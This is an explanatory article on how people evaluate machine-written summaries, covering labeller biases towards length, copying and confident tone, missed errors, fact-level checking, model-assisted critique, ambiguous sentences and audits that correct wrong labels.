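The Dublin team got the same winner as the original study and the Bielefeld team got the opposite one, but neither difference was significant. In Dublin, the four students split two against two on 25 of the 63 pairs, when about 24 such splits would be expected if they had chosen at random.

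The summaries themselves explain much of this. Both programs copy sentences from the same paper, and Junker found that in more than half of the pairs, the two summaries shared at least five of their seven sentences. Going by the published percentages, three pairs were identical. The texts were also highly technical, and the Bielefeld students, who studied computational linguistics and related fields, said afterwards that the jargon and the similarity of the summaries had made it difficult to choose.

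This doesn't prove that human evaluations of summaries can't be reproduced. The original study hadn't established a clear difference in overall quality, and there may not be one. The number of pairs was also small. Even if people truly preferred MemSum 55% of the time, NeuSum would come out ahead in about one in five studies with one vote on each of 63 pairs.

The repeat studies also differed from the original. According to the original paper, evaluators could skip pairs they couldn't decide on, but the released software had no working skip button, so both repeat teams required a choice. The original evaluators also judged coverage and repetition, while the new ones judged only overall quality. The released results contained one score per pair, with no record of individual answers to show how many people had judged it. Mille and Lorandi concluded that the score probably combined four people's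 answers, while Junker recorded it as one person's.

Results on dialogue summaries are more encouraging. In *ReproHum #0043-4*, Lango, Schmidtova and colleagues (2024) repeated an evaluation of how informative such summaries were, using groups with different levels of education, fields of study and native languages. The results were fairly consistent across the groups. A background in language processing made the most difference, more than one in computer science generally. They also found that asking about one quality instead of several may change the results. The MemSum repeats differed from the original in this way, among others.

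## What sways the choice and which errors labellers miss

More votes don't remove errors that labellers share, such as being swayed by a summary's length or confident tone. The effect of any one feature is hard to isolate because features tend to occur together. A longer summary usually contains more information, and one copied from the source text usually contains fewer mistakes, so preferring either may be sensible.

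### Copied wording

In an OpenAI project before the Reddit one described above, labellers liked summaries that copied the source text. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four summaries of a news article or Reddit post and asked for the best one. They trained a model for each kind of text on 60,000 of these choices. The news model copied whole sentences 98% of the time, and the Reddit model did so 71% of the time. Labellers preferred these models' summaries to human-written references for 84% of the articles and 96% of the posts.

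One explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to mark down information that wasn't in the source, but didn't mention copying. The researchers checked a sample of summaries and found that the copying models were accurate for 29 of 30 articles and 26 of 30 posts. Models that had first learned from human-written summaries copied much less, but were accurate for only 20 articles and 11 posts. Labellers preferred the copying models by about three to one or more, which was the right choice if only accuracy counts.

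Labellers also preferred the first few sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written reference 97% of the time, which accuracy doesn't easily explain. The researchers pointed out that copying is very quick to check. A labeller can find a copied sentence in the source at a glance but has to read a paraphrase and compare it, so people who mostly looked for copied sentences could work faster.

These results can't separate the two explanations, because copying and accuracy rose together. To test this directly, researchers could reword a copied summary without changing its facts or length, then ask people to choose between the two versions. Any preference for the copied version would then have to come from its wording or from how easy it is to check.

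Stiennon and colleagues later used posts from the same Reddit collection but trained and supervised their labellers more closely, and copied sentences did badly. So the way the earlier labellers worked probably explains some of their preference for copying. But the references had also improved, because the researchers had removed the shortest ones, which were usually poor.

Even the well-trained labellers gave a news article's first three sentences a higher average score than the reference summary (6.23 out of 7 against 5.54). Most of that gap came from length, as the opening sentences averaged 475 characters and the references 314. The researchers estimated that opening sentences cut to 314 characters would have scored 5.68, which would shrink the gap from 0.69 points to 0.14.

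### Length

The same question hung over the main result on Reddit, where the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries than the references. To adjust for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a model that predicts each choice from two things, which systems wrote the summaries and how their lengths compare:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + k × ln(L_A ÷ L_B)))

Here s is each system's score, L is the length of its summary, and k measures how strongly labellers' choices depend on length. When the two lengths are equal, the last term is zero and only the difference between the systems' scores remains.

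Suppose k is 1, system A's summaries are 40% longer than B's, and labellers choose A 70% of the time. A's log-odds are ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85. Length contributes k × ln(1.4), or 0.34. Subtracting that leaves 0.51, which is a length-adjusted win rate of about 62%.

Adjusting for length lowered the feedback-trained models' win rates against the reference summaries by about five percentage points. The largest model still won about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate the reference summaries.

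Whether a preference for longer summaries is a bias depends on what the extra words contain. If Summary A beats Summary B because it has room to mention the Sunday opening, the extra length is useful. Adjusting for length removes credit for that detail along with any credit for length alone, so it may understate the quality of the longer summaries. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that people's ratings of machine-written texts rose with length only until the texts became repetitive.

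### Rating a summary without the article

Hiding the source article gives a better test of whether people like length for its own sake. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, as part of a benchmark called RoSE. They had crowd workers judge 12 systems' summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles in four ways. The last column shows how closely each system's average result followed the average length of its summaries.

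| What workers saw with the summary | What they did | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rated it as a summary of an unseen article | 0.83 |
| The article | Rated how well it captured the key points | 0.88 |
| The reference summary | Rated how similar the content was | −0.55 |
| The reference and a list of its facts | Marked which facts it contained | −0.30 |

Workers who couldn't see the article still preferred the systems that wrote more. They can't have been checking coverage, but they may reasonably have guessed that a more detailed summary covers more. The last figure is partly due to the scoring, which deducts points from summaries longer than the reference.

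Showing workers the article hardly changed the ranking of systems. The systems' average ratings with and without the article had a correlation of 0.93. For individual summaries the correlation was only 0.53, so workers often gave different scores when they could see the article.

The researchers also compared the ratings four workers gave to summaries with and without the article. A worker's ratings with the article had an average correlation of 0.40 with her own ratings without it, but only 0.19 with other workers' ratings of the same summaries with the article. A worker's general taste in summaries therefore predicted her ratings better than the judgement of colleagues who had read the same article. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only four people and about 20 articles.

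The workers did not necessarily ignore the articles, since a summary that looks good on its own may also be good. Their ratings with the article barely correlated with the fact counts (−0.09), but the facts came from the reference summaries. The references in this collection often leave out key points, so the workers may sometimes have been right to disagree with them.

The RoSE data also help separate fluency from length. Summaries by GPT-3 and BART, an older model, both averaged 69.5 words. Workers who hadn't seen the article rated GPT-3's at 3.72 out of 5 and BART's at 3.58, and those who had seen it rated them at 3.76 and 3.52. Yet GPT-3's summaries contained 27% of the reference facts and BART's 37%. Smoother writing may explain GPT-3's higher ratings, since length can't, though the summaries also differed in content.

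A stricter test of fluency would keep the facts the same and introduce only grammatical errors. It would have limited use today, because nearly all model-written text is fluent. In 2023, Hosking and colleagues found language errors in only about 1% of the texts they examined.

One study of news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides showed that an overall impression can affect judgements that should be separate from it. The study included some texts that models had written in response to a different request. These were obviously off topic, but that didn't make them factually wrong. Crowd workers had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request, yet they reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these texts than in the others. A bad impression seems to have led them to see errors that weren't there, so a good impression may also lead people to miss real ones.

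### Confident tone

To test the effect of tone, Hosking and colleagues gave models a hidden instruction to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers then marked errors in the texts, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The figures exclude texts in which the model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Texts with factual errors, according to workers | According to the researchers | Texts that misrepresented the request or source, according to workers | According to the researchers |
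|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Workers reported fewer errors as the tone became more confident, while the researchers found more. The last two columns matter most for summaries because they cover changes to what the source said. Workers reported these errors a little over half as often as the researchers did in cautious texts, and about an eighth as often in assertive texts.

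The experiment changed more than tone. Cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims, which is probably why they contained fewer factual errors. Judging by the percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 texts in each style, and they could hardly have missed the tone. Still, they found more errors in the assertive texts than in the cautious ones, so greater accuracy can't explain why workers found fewer errors in the assertive texts.

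The usual quality checks would not have caught this problem. In the study's first experiment, workers rated the off-topic texts below the real ones more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. Their chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which the researchers considered good.

Assertive outputs also tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two when different groups of workers judged them. Factual errors and misrepresentations lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. A preference label may therefore only weakly reflect an error in a summary, even when the labeller noticed it.

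The wording of the task can change how closely workers' overall scores follow the errors in a summary. Some workers checked for a list of errors before giving an overall score, while others gave only the score. The first group's scores followed the errors more closely in almost every category.

### Errors in newer summaries

As models improve, the mistakes that remain are harder to catch. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one person scored 51 pairs of model-written summaries of clinical trials from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Factual accuracy averaged 2.29, while avoiding unsupported claims had the lowest average, 1.55. Unsupported claims are harder to confirm than wrong numbers, which are fairly easy to check, because the labeller has to search the whole source.

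People are often bad at marking errors in summaries, and not only because they miss some. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked 124 crowd workers to mark errors in short hotel highlights that a language model had written from longer descriptions. The task included two attention checks, one of which said that a hotel in Dubai had views across the Hudson River. Only 24% of the workers passed, despite three earlier pilot studies and a bonus for passing.

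Experts from the travel company trivago reviewed 60 of the passages that workers had marked as errors, and 32 contained no error. False alarms were more common with longer hotel descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a statement in the description marked it as unsupported, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the search function.

These workers flagged too many errors, while those in the tone experiment flagged too few. The tasks may explain the difference. People asked to highlight errors may assume there are some to find, whereas people answering a yes-or-no question about a whole text can move on once it seems fine.

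Labellers may also forgive a single error in an otherwise correct summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, point out that most benchmarks define a faithful summary as one in which the source supports every sentence. Summary A in the library example fails by that rule because its first sentence gives the wrong number of weeks. A labeller who goes by her overall impression might pass it, since everything else is right.

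The researchers had five language models judge each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks. They then tested whether the benchmarks' labels for whole summaries were closer to the strict rule or to the average of the sentence scores. The average fitted better for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

This method needs care, because the strict rule magnifies the models' own mistakes. If a model misjudges one sentence in ten, it will wrongly reject 57% of completely faithful summaries that have eight sentences:

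1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57

The strict rule could then fit the labels badly even if every labeller had followed it. Zhang and colleagues checked the models against a person's judgements of 492 sentences and calculated that the models' error rates were low enough for the test to work.

A second check is easier to interpret. The researchers took summaries that the benchmark counted as faithful but that all five models had flagged for failing the same test somewhere in the text. A person then reviewed the flagged sentences.

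| Benchmark | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five models | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The range from 2% to 40% suggests that the problem depends heavily on how each benchmark collected its labels. HaluEval is weak evidence about labellers. In its summarisation part, the "faithful" summaries are reference summaries from news sites, and a language model wrote the unfaithful ones. Errors there suggest poor references more than lenient labellers. AggreFact-Other supports the theory better, but its summaries come from earlier models, and a reviewer who sees only flagged sentences may expect to find errors.

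### Checking one fact at a time

If labellers judge whole summaries by general impression, one remedy is to ask them smaller questions. In the RoSE method, someone splits the reference summary into short facts. Labellers then mark whether each fact appears in the machine's summary, and the score is the share of facts that appear.

Take the earlier reference for the library notice: "Harrow Lane library closes on 3 June for eight weeks while builders replace the roof."

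| Fact from the reference | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow Lane library closes | Yes | Yes |
| It closes on 3 June | Yes | Yes |
| It closes for eight weeks | No | Yes |
| Builders replace the roof | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Summary A now loses a quarter of its score for the wrong number, however well it reads. Labellers still have to use some judgement, because Summary B gives eight weeks as the length of the work rather than of the closure, and a strict labeller might answer "no" for B as well.

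Since a longer summary has more chances to include each fact, Liu and colleagues also calculate an adjusted score:

adjusted score = score × e^((1 − L ÷ R) ÷ α)

L is the length of the summary and R the length of the reference. The adjustment applies only when the summary is longer than the reference, and α controls how severe it is. The researchers set α to 2 for CNN and Daily Mail articles. With a reference of 15 words, Summary A (35 words) drops to 0.39 and Summary B (23 words) to 0.77. Summary A therefore loses points for including the Sunday opening, which the reference doesn't mention.

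This can reverse people's preferences on real summaries too. One article in RoSE reported that Chelsea's Oscar had collided with Arsenal's goalkeeper, David Ospina. A summary from BRIO, a model trained specifically for summarising, contained seven of the nine facts in the reference, and GPT-3's contained three. But workers who read the article gave GPT-3's summary 4.00 out of 5 and BRIO's 3.33. GPT-3 left out Ospina's name and the half-time substitution but reported that television pundits thought Chelsea should have had a penalty, which a football fan might well prefer.

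Agreement is much higher with this method. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 for matching facts, compared with 0.35 for rating summaries alone, 0.22 for rating them with the article and 0.27 for rating them against the reference. The samples differed, and answering a yes-or-no question about one fact is easier than giving a score from 1 to 5, so the gap doesn't mean that the workers were more careful.

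The method takes more preparation. The researchers spent 2 to 5 minutes splitting each reference into facts, and about 150 hours in total. At three and a half minutes per reference, a 600-article job would need 35 hours of preparation before labelling began. But the lists of facts can be reused for every new system, so making them is more worthwhile for a benchmark than for a single comparison.

A language model can write the lists of facts instead. *SCURank* uses one to extract facts from several machine-written summaries of the same article, and treats a fact as more important when more of the summaries include it. This means it needs no reference summary, but it would also treat a mistake as important if several models made it.

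Counting facts leaves out much of what makes a summary good. RoSE gives all facts equal weight, so "David Ospina is a goalkeeper" earned as much credit as "Chelsea weren't awarded a penalty". A summary could also present every fact in a confusing order, or put the main point at the end, and still get full marks.

RoSE also doesn't check for false additions. If Summary B included the false claim that the council will double its fines in June, its unadjusted score would still be 1.00. To catch this, a researcher has to split the machine's summary into facts and check each against the source, which requires a new list of facts for every summary.

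When one unsupported fact is enough to fail a summary, checking each claim separately can fail accurate summaries because labelling errors accumulate. A labeller who judges each claim correctly 95% of the time will pass a summary of ten true claims only 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Taking the majority vote of three such labellers on each claim raises this to 93%, if their mistakes are independent. Votes are more useful here than on whole summaries, because a fluent style or confident tone is less likely to affect an answer about one plain fact.

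The size of the units also matters. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis on two datasets in which people had labelled individual sentences, and the average again fitted better than the strict rule. People had passed some sentences that contained an unsupported claim alongside true ones, like the first sentence of Summary A.

### Sources too long to read

All of this assumes that labellers can read the source. A 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute, so three labellers would spend about 20 hours in total reading it before comparing any summaries.

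In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarise short sections of a book, then combine those summaries in stages until a single summary covered the whole book. This let labellers judge each step by reading only the text that went into it. People who had read the books then rated the final summaries. About 5% matched the quality of human-written ones, and many of the others read more like lists of events than coherent accounts.

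Judging summaries in stages makes the work manageable, but it can hide mistakes. Suppose the summary of chapter three wrongly says that the butler has left the house. A labeller at the next stage sees that summary instead of the chapter, so she will prefer the version that repeats the mistake. Similarly, someone judging a summary of chapter two can't know that a key left on a table will solve the mystery in chapter thirty. Adding labellers at either stage wouldn't help, because they would lack the same information.

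Another solution is to find people who have already read the book. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) did this for *FABLES*, which covers model-written summaries of 26 novels published in 2023 and 2024. The readers checked 3,158 claims for about $5,200, or $1.65 a claim. Most of the false claims concerned events or a character's state, and showing that they were false usually took indirect reasoning about the story rather than a keyword search.

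The readers also noticed faults that no list of claims could capture, such as the omission of important events and too much attention to the end of the book. Checking claims and asking for an overall opinion therefore complement each other. The approach depends on recruiting suitable readers, which is feasible for popular novels but much harder for a 900-page planning inquiry.

### Help from a model

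A language model can also point out possible flaws for a labeller to check. Ziegler and colleagues had similarly suggested asking labellers to describe what is wrong with each summary instead of asking which is best. Two labellers may agree that two flaws are real even if they disagree about which matters more.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether critiques written by a model help labellers find flaws in summaries of short passages. Labellers who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't.

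The critiques also helped labellers find flaws planted by people whom the researchers had asked to write misleading summaries. This suggests that labellers didn't report more flaws only because they accepted whatever the model told them. It is good evidence that assistance can make labellers more accurate, at least about flaws they can check in a short text. The evidence is weaker for a book, where a labeller may have no practical way to check a critique.

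Assistance can also make labellers' mistakes more alike. Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 errors and an unaided labeller notices 40. An assistant flags 60 of the errors, and labellers confirm 90% of those. They might search for the other 40 as carefully as before and notice 40% of them, or rely on the assistant and notice only 10%. The table counts an error as found if any labeller reports it, and assumes that each labeller's oversights are unrelated to the others'.

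| | Found by one labeller | Found by three labellers |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 40 | 78 |
| Assistance, and they keep searching | 70 | 91 |
| Assistance, and they mostly rely on it | 58 | 71 |

In the last row, each labeller does better with the critiques than without them, but the group does worse than three labellers without critiques. The labellers would also agree more often, because they all saw the same critiques. A researcher who looked only at the agreement rate would conclude that the labels had improved.

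Improvement is harder to define for an overall choice between two summaries. A critique that points out the wrong number of weeks in Summary A gives the labeller a fact she may have missed. It also draws her attention to accuracy and away from the Sunday opening, much as a list of errors influenced the overall scores in the study by Hosking and colleagues. If she then switches to B, she may have corrected an oversight or adopted the assistant's priorities.

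Researchers can find out how much labellers use an assistant to help them judge and how much they just pass on its opinion. To do this, they can record each labeller's choice and reasons before she sees the assistant's critiques, as they would before a discussion between labellers, and include a few false critiques. If she rejects the false ones and changes her mind only after checking the source, she is using the assistant as help. A labeller who accepts nearly all the false critiques is mostly passing on the assistant's opinion.

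## Whether human labels define the right answer

When we say that a labeller missed an error, we assume that there was a right answer to find. Some questions about summaries clearly have one, but the answers to others depend on what a group of people likes or on a rule that somebody made up.

### Measurement, estimate or decision

Whether Summary A gives the right length for the library's closure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The notice gives eight weeks and the summary gives six, so the summary is wrong. A label on this question is a measurement, and it is wrong if it doesn't match the source. If nine out of ten labellers overlook the number, all nine labels are wrong, and one person can show this by pointing to the sentence in the notice.

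When the question is which summary the library's borrowers prefer, a label is an estimate of what the group would choose. If 60% of borrowers would choose A, a majority of three borrowers picked at random will still choose B about 35% of the time. The label B would then be wrong about the group's preference, even though all three answered honestly. The researcher also has to decide whether she wants the preferences of borrowers who have noticed the wrong number or of borrowers reading as they normally do, since the two could differ.

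When labellers judge which summary follows the council's house style, the council's rules determine the right answer. Suppose the council allows at most 30 words. If summary A has 35 words and summary B has 23, the correct label is B, even if every borrower prefers A. The limit may be unwise, but the label is wrong only if the labeller misapplied the rule. If the council raises the limit to 40 words next year, the old labels will be out of date even though nobody made a mistake.

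| Question | What the label is | When it is wrong | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source support every claim? | A measurement of a fact | The source doesn't bear it out | Look at the source again |
| Which summary do readers prefer? | An estimate of a group's preference | Most of the group would choose the other summary | Ask more of the group |
| Does the summary follow the house style? | The application of a decision | The labeller misapplied the rule | Reread the rule, or ask whoever made it |

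The question "Which summary is better?" doesn't distinguish between these kinds of label, so people who use the labels can easily mistake one kind for another. In the OpenAI project, Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment, so a labeller who consistently differed from them was wrong by definition. Someone who cites the same labels as evidence of what Reddit users like is treating the researchers' decision about what counts as good as an estimate of those users' preferences.

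### Sentences with two correct readings

Even factual consistency, which seems the criterion most likely to have a single correct answer, can depend on how a reader interprets a sentence. Suppose a summary of the library notice reads "The council has dropped fines in June." One reader takes this to mean that there are no fines on books due in June, which is accurate. Another, who understands English equally well, takes it to mean that nobody will pay a fine in June, even on a book that was due in May, which is inaccurate because the notice doesn't promise that.

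In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how common such sentences are. Their main subject was MADISSE, a system in which several language models debate whether a summary is faithful to its source. Half the models are told at the start to believe that it is, and half that it isn't. The researchers concluded that some summaries have no single right label. They call a summary ambiguous if people can correctly interpret it in more than one way, given the source, and the interpretations lead to opposite judgements of its faithfulness.

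One example is a summary of a news story about Angela Merkel. According to the summary, she said that Europe could no longer completely depend on others, after "US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The article covers Trump's refusal to recommit to the Paris climate deal and mentions Brexit separately. The summary is therefore faithful if the phrase means that Merkel spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, but not if it means that Trump commented on both subjects.

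To count such cases, Koupaee and colleagues had professional linguists reread 770 sentences from the meeting summaries in *TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024). That dataset had labeled each sentence in a set of dialogue summaries as either consistent or inconsistent with its source, with no third option, and explained what was wrong with the inconsistent ones. The final count was 131 ambiguous sentences, or 17%. Koupaee and colleagues sorted ambiguities into 16 types, most of which fall into three broad groups. The examples below apply them to the library notice.

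| Source of the ambiguity | Share of ambiguous sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The summary relies on reasoning that the source leaves out | 29% | "Borrowers will have further to travel." |
| The words have more than one meaning, or a vague one | 29% | "The council has dropped fines in June." |
| The summary drops or merges context | 34% | "The Mill Street branch will open on Sundays." |
| Other | 7% | |

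The 17% figure is rough because people found it hard to agree on what was ambiguous. The linguists' chance-corrected agreement was about 0.40. Two experts then reviewed both linguists' answers for each sentence and made the final decision, after which the reported agreement was 0.73.

Some of the types also seem to stretch the definition. In one example from the instructions, a document describes a street festival on 2 and 3 February, and the summary states that some streets will be closed on those days. That sentence has only one meaning, but labellers could disagree about it because nobody has told them whether a reasonable deduction counts as support. Adding a line to the instructions would fix this. A rule could also decide how to label the Merkel sentence, for instance by failing any summary that a reader could reasonably misread, but the label would then partly reflect a decision about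 how to treat misreadings and would no longer be a pure measurement.

When the researchers removed the ambiguous sentences, every model evaluator they tested agreed more with the human labels. This fits the idea that ambiguity had been lowering agreement. But removing almost any set of difficult sentences would probably raise agreement too, so a better test would compare this increase with the increase from removing equally difficult sentences that have one clear meaning.

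### When disagreement is worth keeping

If some sentences have two correct readings, a split vote can be more informative than a unanimous one. Aroyo and Welty argued in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that it is a myth that each item has one correct answer, and that disagreement between labellers can show which items are unclear. Plank (2022) made a similar case and proposed the term "human label variation", which doesn't imply that anyone is wrong. Suppose seven labellers call the sentence about fines consistent and three call it inconsistent. A majority vote records only "consistent" and loses the fact that readers take the sentence in two ways, which could help an editor fix it.

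Some disagreement between labellers may come from inattention. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) had three Mechanical Turk workers judge whether each of 400 texts was consistent with a source. On the texts where language models had disputed the original label, the workers' chance-corrected agreement was −0.004, about what guessing would produce, even after the researchers had rejected clearly invalid work. Two of the researchers reached 0.49 on disputed texts before discussing them, so the texts weren't hopelessly unclear. A split among those workers probably reflects who did the labelling rather than anything about the text.

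Disagreement is worth keeping only if the researcher can tell where it comes from. One simple check is to ask the same labellers again a month later. Suppose 60% of them choose Summary A the first time. If they all have settled opinions, each will repeat their first answer. If each is close to guessing, with a 60% chance of choosing A on any given day, only 52% will repeat their answer on average (0.6² + 0.4²).

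She can also look at where the splits fall. Five labellers who each slip on one pair in ten, at random, will split three to two on about 8% of pairs:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² × 0.1³ = 0.081

If 20% of pairs split that way, occasional slips can't explain them all. If five new labellers then split on mostly the same pairs, something about those pairs is causing the disagreement. The cause could still be an error that is hard to spot and that half the labellers miss, so she would also have to read the pairs.

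The most direct way to test a suspected ambiguity is to rewrite the sentence. "The council has dropped fines in June" could become "The council will not charge fines on books due in June" for one group of labelers and "Nobody will pay a library fine in June" for another. If everyone now accepts the first and rejects the second, the original wording caused the disagreement. If labelers still disagree, they are probably not reading carefully.

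Reasons also help, and Koupaee and colleagues have some evidence for this from models. They tested several ways of detecting ambiguous sentences automatically and scored each by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. Guessing would score 50%. When they asked one model 41 times whether a summary was faithful and took a near-even split in its answers as a sign of ambiguity, they scored 52%, barely better than guessing. When they gave a model the arguments from a debate and asked whether both sides had a sound case, they scored 71%. People may differ from models here, but a researcher who collects a sentence of explanation with each answer can at least check whether the minority had a sound case.

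### Letting labellers accept more than one answer

A labelling page that makes people choose one answer can hide ambiguity. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) proposes asking people to tick every answer they consider defensible. For example, ten people could judge two sentences, first by choosing one answer for each and then by ticking all the answers they consider defensible.

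| | Forced choice | People who accept "inconsistent" |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 6 consistent, 4 inconsistent | 4 of 10 |
| Second sentence | 6 consistent, 4 inconsistent | 9 of 10 |

The forced choices are the same for both sentences, but a publisher who holds back any sentence that at least half of readers could fairly call inconsistent would print only the first.

This affects the scoring of model judges. A judge and a person might both think that either answer is defensible, yet pick different ones when forced to choose. An ordinary agreement rate counts that as a mistake by the judge. Guerdan and colleagues instead compare the share of people who accept each answer with how often the judge accepts it, and add up the squared differences. Suppose 90% of people accept "consistent" for the second sentence and 90% accept "inconsistent". A judge that accepts "consistent" 80% of the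 time and "inconsistent" always gets

(0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.9 − 1.0)² = 0.02

where 0 would be a perfect match. A judge that only ever accepts "inconsistent" gets 0.82, although it gives the same answer as four of the ten people.

The researchers tested this on 11 rating tasks, some of which used summaries from *SummEval* and from QAGS, a dataset on factual consistency. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the new measure. In the task of estimating the share of fluent summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least biased. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points to the error.

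Those figures depend on assumptions about which other answers the labellers would have accepted, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers assumed a range of possibilities and calculated the results for each. The 31% shows how badly the usual method could go wrong, but measuring how often it does requires new data from real labellers. The new dataset could be small, since in the simulations, having both kinds of answer for 100 items worked almost as well as having them for the whole dataset.

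The researchers' first and simpler advice is to tell people, where possible, what to do when more than one answer seems right, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe", or a "tie" for comparing two summaries. Ticking several boxes is for tasks where nobody can write such a rule. It would be a poor way to handle the wrong number of weeks in Summary A, because no careful reader could defend calling that number correct.

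### Original labels that were wrong

Sometimes the label is a mistake. Nahum and colleagues looked for mistakes in four datasets on factual consistency, including one of news summaries. They had four language models judge 160 items from each dataset, using four differently worded prompts, and combined the models' answers. Where the combined answer contradicted the original label, two of the researchers judged the item again without seeing either one, then discussed their disagreements.

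| Type of text | Labels that the models disputed | Labels that the researchers found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| Dialogue replies | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| Claims to verify | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

For the summaries, the models disagreed with 63 labels and were right about 27, so replacing those labels with the models' answers would have introduced more errors than it fixed. But across the datasets, when the models' confidence was above 95%, over two thirds of the labels they disagreed with were wrong.

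Whether a label is wrong can depend on the labeling rule. In one of the corrected items, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the text reads "She is the nominee in 2016". The original label was "inconsistent". Nahum and colleagues count that as an error, which seems fair. But under a stricter rule that every sentence must make sense by itself, the original label would be correct, because the sentence never identifies "she".

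The 16.9% error rate is probably too low, because nobody rechecked the 97 summaries on which the models and the original label agreed. If 5% of those labels were also wrong, the true rate would be about 20%. Estimating it would require rechecking a random sample of the undisputed labels.

This gap also biases the corrected labels towards the models used to dispute them. A label could change only if the combined models had disagreed with it, and only to their answer. Their agreement with the summary labels could therefore only stay the same or rise, and it rose from 60.6% to 77.5%. GPT-4, one of the four, climbed from third to first in a ranking of nine models. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the original labels, dropped from second to eighth. Much of this change may be deserved, since GPT-4o also improved and was not among the four models, though it could make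 many of the same judgments as GPT-4.

### Revising labels through audits

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) from Duke University, Boston University and Amazon propose making this kind of correction routine with a method called audit-then-score. When a model's answer contradicts the current label, the model must supply evidence. An auditor, such as a human expert, compares this evidence with the reasons recorded for the existing label and changes the label if the new case is stronger. The researchers score the model only after this audit.

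The researchers tested the method on claims from long research reports written by AI systems. These claims are harder to check than a summary because the evidence is spread across the scientific literature rather than contained in one source. The labellers were PhD-level specialists who proposed research questions in fields where they had published, then chose the reports they felt most confident about. The researchers already knew the answers for 143 of the claims. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

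Working alone, they got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. After three rounds of auditing answers from increasingly capable models, they got 90.9%.

They didn't just copy the models. The first round took them from about 61% to 80%, and the researchers broke down what happened:

| Expert at first | Model | Expert after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
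| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

The model was right on about 73% of these claims, so experts who always deferred to it would have ended at 73% accuracy instead of 80%. Experts accepted the model's correction four times out of five when they were wrong and it was right, and switched to its wrong answer about one time in six when they were right. This is good evidence that people can judge a specific challenge well even if they are poor at finding errors unaided.

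Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained errors that the researchers had planted, so someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The experts' low score of 60.8% therefore means mainly that they accepted many false claims. Part of their later improvement could come from growing more suspicious in general, which would rarely hurt their score when so few claims were true. They also saw the same claims four times, so some of the gain may come from looking again.

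The whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work. On the claims used for testing, the three audit rounds took about a third of the effort, because the experts had fewer disputed claims to check each time, from 621 at first to 182 in the last round. As with the corrections by Nahum and colleagues, an audit that checks only the labels that models disagree with can bias the labels towards those models' tendencies. Huang and colleagues plan a new expert review whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

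Audits like this suit labels for factual accuracy. If the library dataset marks Summary A as accurate, a model can quote the eight weeks from the notice to show that it isn't, and the auditor should change the label. If the label instead records that most borrowers preferred A, neither that quotation nor a persuasive argument for B makes it wrong, because the label is about what borrowers chose. If the label records whether a summary follows a house style, the auditor mainly needs the style guide to check it.

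### Reference summaries that labellers rank last

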